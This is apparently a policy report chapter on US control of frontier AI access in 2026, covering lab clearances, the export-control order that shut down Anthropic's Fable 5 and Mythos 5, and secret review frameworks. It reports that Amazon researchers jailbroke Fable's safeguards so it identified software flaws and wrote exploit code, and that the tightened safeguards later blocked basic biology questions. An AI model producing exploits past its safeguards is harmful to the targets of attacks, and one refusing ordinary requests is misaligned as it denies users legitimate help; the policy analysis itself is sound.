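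Clearances would give developers the benefit of searches and prosecutions that only a government can carry out. They would also let officials share classified warnings with laboratory staff. A developer whose security chief has no clearance might never learn that a foreign agency is trying to recruit its engineers.

Current law does not easily support requiring security clearances for people who handle a company's model weights, because the weights are not ordinarily government information and so cannot be classified. Some employees of developers that do classified work already hold clearances, but extending them to everyone who handles commercial weights would require a new legal basis or a much larger government role in the research.

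A clearance requirement would affect foreign-born researchers most. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. First degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality, and many of these people may since have become citizens. But clearances are generally open only to US citizens, with rare, limited exceptions. A rule covering all research staff could push skilled people to competitors abroad, who would then gain their knowledge without theft. The June 2026 order on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models raised the same problem.

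The number of researchers a clearance requirement would exclude depends on whom it covers. Suppose 400 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are not citizens. Requiring clearances for everyone would exclude all 400. Requiring them only for the 50 people who can copy weights would affect about 20, if the same share of that group were not citizens, and those 20 could move to other research.

A narrow rule would also cause less delay. Top Secret investigations of 1,000 people would cost about $5.9 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. The wait of about five months per person would hurt the developer more, because a competitor may release several models in that time. A large batch of applications could also lengthen the queue for everyone else.

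Clearances would make it easier for the government to classify research, though they would not make it secret by themselves. If research were classified, outside scientists could no longer use it to check a developer's safety claims, and staff might need official permission before publishing. Supporters can argue that publishing a method for building a dangerous model is itself a risk. That is a good reason to protect a few technical details, but a poor reason to classify evidence that a model is unsafe. Officials also have a long record of restricting too much.

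Employees who want to report dangers would have the most to fear from a clearance system. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked employers not to punish people who raise safety concerns, even if they go public after internal channels fail. Workers with clearances can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to a journalist. If an agency revokes a worker's clearance in retaliation, the worker may also lose their job. Courts have rarely reviewed the merits of revocations since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

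OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 and accused the researcher of leaking information. Aschenbrenner says a memo warning the board about weak security was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies. At a lab whose staff needed security clearances, a similar dispute could have ended a researcher's career across the whole industry without a public explanation.

The known cases offer limited support for requiring security clearances for everyone at a laboratory. Outside recipients leaked the LLaMA and Mistral weights, and Cathedral came in through a supplier's software. A citizenship requirement would have kept out Ding, but also many honest colleagues. Hanssen, Schulte and others stole secrets while holding clearances. The case is stronger for government checks on the few dozen people who could copy the most dangerous weights. The FBI's check for work with dangerous pathogens is a more suitable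 model than a full clearance, because it applies published rules, allows appeals and does not require every applicant to be a citizen. Congress could add a condition that no one may lose access for reporting a safety problem to a regulator.

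## How export licensing was applied to two AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without an export licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

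### Encryption and model weights

The US government had tried to control software exports before, most famously with encryption. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to sell it abroad. Some offered a weaker version for export. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in its export version. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying possible values.

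Foreign customers therefore got weak protection, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could find it online or buy it from a company outside the United States. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's licensing system. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail products after a single review.

The encryption disputes left some doubt about whether export law can reach intangible code. In 1999 an appeals panel found that licensing encryption source code violated free speech, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, nevertheless treats the disputes as having settled that export law can reach such code.

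In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but not weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

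The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations after the announcement, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. In June 2026 the regulations therefore contained an unenforced control on model weights and no published control on sending a question to a hosted model.

### Eighteen days in June

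Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a jailbreak. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning.

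Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered a programmer in Toronto, a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco,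 and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

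On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had examined the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

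The exemption did not cover Fable, so for four days approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody else could use Fable, the safer one. Allowing access in that order makes sense only if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

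### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon has not published the report that prompted the order, so most descriptions of it come from people with a stake in the dispute. Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and that the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The disagreement is about how much that mattered.

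According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated.

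In his letter, Lutnick gave the broader reason that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Kessler said such assessments came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

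Amazon has said little. It told Axios that governments often ask for its security advice and that it keeps those discussions private. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the safeguards' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing deep research into software flaws, but she did not discuss the report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so the warning went against some of Amazon's financial interests.

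Anthropic replied that other models could do what Fable had done. It tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so on that evidence Chinese military intelligence could already get everything in the Amazon report from a domestic supplier.

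Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws described in the report but weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets past a classifier on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, where older models could not match Fable. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot check this without the report. The company's account also became less dismissive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, mentioned only minor,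 known flaws, while its 30 June account included the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the department's own testers thought so, the government's case for an emergency looks even weaker, and it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified giving the company 90 minutes.

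Officials may have had another reason. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could distil it. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with it. If officials had such evidence, improving Fable's classifier would not have solved the problem.

Hoefer also distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. The model may add to what adversaries can already do, or it may have a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's comparison with other models addresses only the first ground. Hoefer takes the second seriously because a government cannot recall a capability once it has spread. That is a good argument for acting early on weights, but it is less persuasive for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off if better evidence emerges.

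### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Amazon's security testers helped improve the protections, according to Herzog. CAISI tested the protections, but Anthropic did not report in its announcement how many attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting company HackerOne, and began setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock.

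Anthropic also promised government officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government testing.

Lutnick made the withdrawal depend on similar promises. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releases, and disclose malicious use of the two models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane analysed the letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

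Within days, some users complained that Fable's stricter safeguards blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. A model that writes exploits could plausibly interest those users. But the order applied to every country, including close allies, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers so broadly.

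Both powers cover exports, reexports and transfers, so the government has to show that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives something that export law controls. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers whether this could be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model.

The model weights fit export controls most easily because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the provider's servers when someone sends a prompt, so Rozenshtein concludes that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

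The model's answers do reach the user, and Rozenshtein thinks export rules arguably cover answers that help with cyberattacks, because the rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count as technology, for example, but an answer about a lawyer's contract would not.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers would help someone build. Also, until the model writes an answer, the user has only potential access to technology, which the Bureau has said is not a release.

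The remaining reading, on which the order depended, is that access to the running model counts as an export. The Bureau's past practice suggests otherwise. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau did not consider remote use of cloud software an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. A Fable user does not see the model's weights, design or source code.

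The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with reverse engineering object code. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can often reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, an ordinary answer from a model should not count as a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

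The comparison works well for a single user but less well for an organised campaign, such as the distillation of Claude that Anthropic blames on three Chinese companies. Even so, a rule against that kind of extraction would be based on volume, patterns of use and links between accounts, since a Canadian who asks for help with one program copies almost nothing.

The essay also considers whether an exemption for widely distributed software might protect Fable. Other laws might not have served the government better. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which limits the government's power to control "informational materials".

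Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has regularly sent is-informed letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but that a letter covering every foreigner in the world is new. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public, and its text weakens the most promising theory because Lutnick did not limit the order to dangerous answers.

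Existing law probably supports a licence requirement for sending weights abroad, and perhaps one for specific answers that contain controlled technology. It gives much less support to a ban on all foreign use.

### The lawsuit and later rules

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company, which employs Canadian developers in Canada, claimed that losing Fable had done "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

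The government withdrew the order a week later, and by early December no ruling on the legal question had been reported. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, but Legion can answer that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the requirement.

Kessler defended that option in July. He said an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications, and this one had not gone through such a review. He added that AI companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before a release.

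The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clearer power to regulate remote use of controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it and its Senate companion. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

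The bill would let the Bureau regulate remote use of a controlled item, but the Bureau would still have to make the model a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through a published entry, with technical thresholds, in a temporary category known as 0Y521. That would be slower than a private letter, but developers could find out before a launch whether they needed a licence.

The November 2026 rule on remote access covers advanced chips in data centres. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the same rule removed the classification for AI model weights, so the export controls now have no specific entry for the models that run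 on those chips.

The rule is still a better model for access tiers than the June order. It is based on where the customer's parent company is headquartered and how much computing power the customer gets. The Bureau published the rule, explained its reasons and invited comments, although the rule took effect immediately.

### Why nationality was the wrong test

The June order did not match the problem that prompted it, because an American criminal could have used Amazon's jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The eventual fix was a classifier that checked everyone's requests. The order also barred people with legitimate uses, such as a hospital engineer in Canada who might only have wanted a patch.

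Nationality is a poor guide even to foreign influence. The order covered a British citizen on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with US permanent residency. Joshua Schulte and Robert Hanssen, who betrayed American secrets, were both American. Citizenship can matter when a government has evidence about a particular country's intelligence service, but then it is one fact to weigh along with a person's employer, work and conduct.

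The test is also easy to evade. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that Anthropic did not ask for nationality at sign-up, that users can disguise their location, and that an American could forward the model's answers to anyone. It argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That goes too far, because the shutdown showed that the provider's servers are a chokepoint where Anthropic could stop every request within hours, even though it did not know who was sending them.

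### The records needed for selective compliance

A provider could have complied without shutting everyone out only if it already had several kinds of records when the letter arrived. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to map their users and every system that could access the models, and a provider needs much the same information on a larger scale.

| Record | Why the provider would need it |
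|---|---|
| Each user's citizenship and US residency status | The order depended on both, and an ordinary driving licence proves neither |
| Employer, and the location of its parent company | To apply an exemption for approved organisations |
| Products and automated programs that call the model | Foreign staff may reach it through an internal tool |
| Model names, aliases and fallback routes | An old setting may send requests to a suspended model |
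| The time each account lost access | To prove compliance to the Commerce Department |

People who use a model through a customer's product are the hardest to identify. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a contract-review tool on Fable and sells it to a law firm in Madrid. Anthropic sees the Ohio company's API key but may not know that a Spanish lawyer wrote the request. The Ohio company would have to check its users' nationality and report the result, or route the Madrid firm to another model.

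Collecting all this from everyone would be excessive, because many users only want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. At $3 per identity check, the price assumed in the earlier budget, checking 100 million people would cost $300 million and create an enormous store of passport images.

For restricted tiers the burden is much smaller, because the provider already vets the organisations. During the application, it could record each applicant's country, parent company and connected products, and ask the applicant to keep records of its staff's nationalities in case a licence requires them. The provider should also rehearse a partial shutdown by suspending one test organisation or one country and confirming that the others still have access.

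### What licensing individual users would mean

The Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 fiscal year and took an average of 38 days to process each one. Federal rules generally give the departments involved 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Waits may now be longer, because exporters reported a serious backlog in 2025. A group of senators proposed reforms to the licensing system in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

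At the 2023 average processing time, an application filed on 12 June would have received a decision on 20 July, nearly three weeks after the government withdrew the whole order. Anthropic has released several new models since then. If each needed new licences, a user might get permission to use a model shortly before Anthropic replaced it.

The table compares possible licensing schemes with the 2023 caseload. The numbers of applicants are assumptions.

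| Who needs a separate licence | Applications | Compared with a year's caseload |
|---|---|---|
| 200 approved organisations | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ten foreign employees at each of them | 2,000 | 5% |
| 20,000 foreign security professionals | 20,000 | 53% |
| One million foreign users of a public model | 1,000,000 | 26 times |
| 100 million foreign users | 100,000,000 | About 2,600 times |

Even if the Bureau became ten times as productive, it would need more than two and a half years to process one million applications, assuming it did nothing else. If each application took an official four hours, the Bureau would need about 2,200 full-time staff to finish in one year. A single licence could cover many people, which would make the number of applications manageable, but the government would then be approving a group and relying on somebody else to check its members.

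### Licensing organisations instead

Lutnick's exemption of 26 June named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so they did not have to sort staff by nationality. A bank on the list could let its whole security team use Mythos, and the government had to assess only the bank. Anthropic already admits customers to its higher tiers in a similar way, so a provider can enforce this kind of exemption with existing account controls.

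The list had a serious gap because the approval that Anthropic announced covered only US organisations, although Project Glasswing already included foreign infrastructure operators. At the end of June the company was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Attacks also hit organisations outside the US. WannaCry, for example, used leaked American tools and disrupted English hospitals. Leaving allied hospitals and power companies off the list for weeks gives attackers time to find flaws before those organisations do.

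A standing licence would work better than an emergency exemption. It could name the organisation, the model capabilities the organisation may use, the work it may use them for and the countries where its staff may work. The licence would cover later models with the same capabilities, and the organisation would report changes of ownership and any misuse. Officials could approve a hospital in an allied country if that country's cybersecurity agency vouched for it. If they learned of a threat from one company, they could suspend that company's access without cutting off the others.

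Small firms would find it hardest to get onto such a list, since officials are more likely to know a national bank than a twelve-person testing company. The government could let a provider add firms that meet published criteria and tell officials afterwards. The few organisations that need the most dangerous capabilities would face deeper checks. The government should not require export licences for the public version. Fable's protection depends on classifiers that work the same way regardless of the user's nationality, so if they fail badly enough to justify a shutdown, Americans should lose access too.

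## Who decides on tiers and admissions

The Commerce Department did not publish the names of the organisations it let back onto Mythos in June or its reasons for choosing them, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the American advocacy group Protect Democracy. This meant that a bank left off the list could not find out why it was excluded.

Developers make most access decisions on their own, as Anthropic does for Defense Access. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers and US officials can choose early users together. A statute could also give these decisions to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator some of the necessary powers, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a US regulator.

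| | Developer alone | Developer and government | Regulator under statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The company | Officials and the company, in private | Legislators, then an agency |
| Who can see them | Everyone, if the company publishes them | Companies that officials have briefed | Everyone, apart from sensitive details |
| What a refused applicant can do | Reapply or use another company's model | Nothing under the order itself | A developer can go to court, but neither the Act nor the bill gives refused users an appeal |

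A developer acting alone can decide quickly and knows its own model best. But it sells the model, so it has a reason to admit a large customer that a neutral judge might refuse. It also has no duty to explain its decisions to small customers.

### The White House objection in April

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In April it wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access, but the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, which the NSA was already using.

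Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and described its talks with the government as collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

The security concern was reasonable, since every new organisation adds staff who could misuse the model or lose their credentials. The capacity concern was a poor reason to control access, because it made the government a customer asking its supplier to turn other customers away. A government that needs guaranteed capacity can pay to reserve it.

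On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, although the White House had opposed admitting half that number. It is unclear whether officials had withdrawn their objection by then.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the same day. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

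The first was a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and setting a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to select "trusted partners" that will get it early. The order also directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

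The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days, the two periods would take up 29% to 50% of the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up. The added delay may be shorter, because a developer can do its own testing at the same time. Even without such an order, Anthropic waited two months between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5.

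Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials reject as a trusted partner cannot sue under it.

### The unpublished framework

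The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish the text. A White House official said the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

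Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
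- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the limits on access may apply to a developer's own staff. That would be a significant change, because companies often use new models internally long before they sell them. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the three companies that saw the draft won one concession, which lets them keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference.

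Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration may later extend the framework to open models. Mitchell's sources gave two reasons for keeping the framework private: national security, and that officials were still changing it. The second reason is weak because the government could publish a first version and then update it, as agencies do with other guidance.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

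Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order makes only the tests secret, and the wording of the order supports that reading. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown.

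### How voluntary the framework is

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how much influence officials can have without formal power to block a model. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such approvals amount to licensing, because developers had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

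The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a firm critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial. Still, the Bureau of Industry and Security's July warning to uncooperative companies gave developers good reason to comply.

This arrangement makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The government can say the company chose to limit its release, and the company can say it did what the government asked. A customer who loses access has no formal decision to challenge.

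### What a regulator could do under a statute

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would set out the government's emergency powers in law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

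A provisional order would need a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

These rules would have changed the argument over Fable 5. The bill counts help with cyber weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's evidence that other models found the same flaws, which it published in a blog post, would therefore have been a legal defence. But the shutdown lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it, and it might have ended before any hearing finished.

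The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around that by citing another reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model.

An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further. It would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

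The European Union has already published its powers to examine models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to help. A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. A company that refuses can be fined but can challenge the fine in court. RUSI contrasts these powers with the US order, whose threshold outsiders cannot see. It also admits that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office regulates them.

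None of these laws would help a small testing firm that Anthropic had turned away, because they regulate developers and models but not who gets access. A legislature that wanted fair admissions would have to add rules, such as a duty to publish criteria and explain refusals.

### Could the government classify a private model?

Under the executive order on classification, the US government normally cannot take full control of admissions by classifying a company's model weights, because they are not government information. The NSA can classify only its own tests and results, and agencies can classify work they pay for.

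Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing them or producing their fuel is secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. People often call this information "born secret". Someone who worked out a bomb design at home could commit a crime by passing it on with reason to believe it would harm the United States.

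The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had used public sources and interviews to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the secret parts, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article in November.

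The case therefore left it unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a secret that a private person has worked out independently. It also showed that an order against one publisher fails once somebody else reaches the same result. The ban lasted about six months, roughly as long as it now takes for a restricted cyber capability to appear in open-weight models.

The Act might apply to a model's answer that explained how to design a nuclear weapon. It does not cover software exploits or viruses. Congress could write a similar rule for those, but it would be very hard to follow. A developer could unknowingly create a secret by finishing a training run, and the first engineer to test the model might need a clearance to read its answers. The developer could also argue that the rule violated free speech, as encryption researchers did in the 1990s. A born-secret rule would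 do more damage to AI than it does to nuclear research, because millions of people use general AI models and few have a peaceful use for a bomb design.

Patent law offers a milder approach. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review patent applications, including those from private inventors. If they conclude that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, though the government can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation.

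The law would rarely apply to model weights, because developers keep them as trade secrets instead of patenting them. But its time limit and compensation requirement would be useful in any statute that let officials restrict a private model. If the government had to compensate developers for lost sales, it would have a reason to end restrictions promptly.

### Appeals

The clearance system gives rejected applicants more protection than AI access programmes do. A contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance usually receives written reasons and can reply. The employee can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The losing side can go to an appeal board. The government may withhold details whose release would damage national security.

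Courts rarely reconsider the merits of a clearance decision. Thomas Egan, a worker at a US submarine base, lost his job in the 1980s after the Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. The Court reasoned that the executive branch should be the one to predict whether someone will protect secrets.

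Courts can still consider whether an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution. In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali blocked the Trump administration from applying an order revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

Anthropic, by contrast, can refuse or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Constitutional guarantees of a fair process generally bind governments rather than companies, so a refused firm has little to argue in court beyond the terms of its contract. The government helps review every application to Anthropic's top cyber tier, so officials could influence a refusal there. The firm might then try to sue their agency, but it would first have to prove who made the decision.

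Developers have more recourse than a twelve-person testing firm, which could hardly afford to sue the government. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge paused a government ban on its tools, writing that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

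The case for deferring to the government in *Egan* rests on the government's responsibility for national security. A company has no such responsibility, so it has less reason to leave its refusals unexplained. It could give each rejected applicant a short written reason, accept new evidence and have a second reviewer decide within a fixed time. The reviewer could withhold details that would help an attacker pass next time. Appeals made up only about 1% of the access-programme budget above. Publishing the share of successful appeals would also show whether the first reviewers were turning away too many honest people.

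### Do the rules favour large companies?

Smaller and open-source developers say that the largest companies helped write rules that others cannot read. That is partly true, since three leading developers commented on the draft while most smaller companies were left out of the August meetings. Many smaller developers may have no model that meets the threshold, so the framework would not burden them. Nolan points out that leaving out open models could even help companies trying to catch up. But customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

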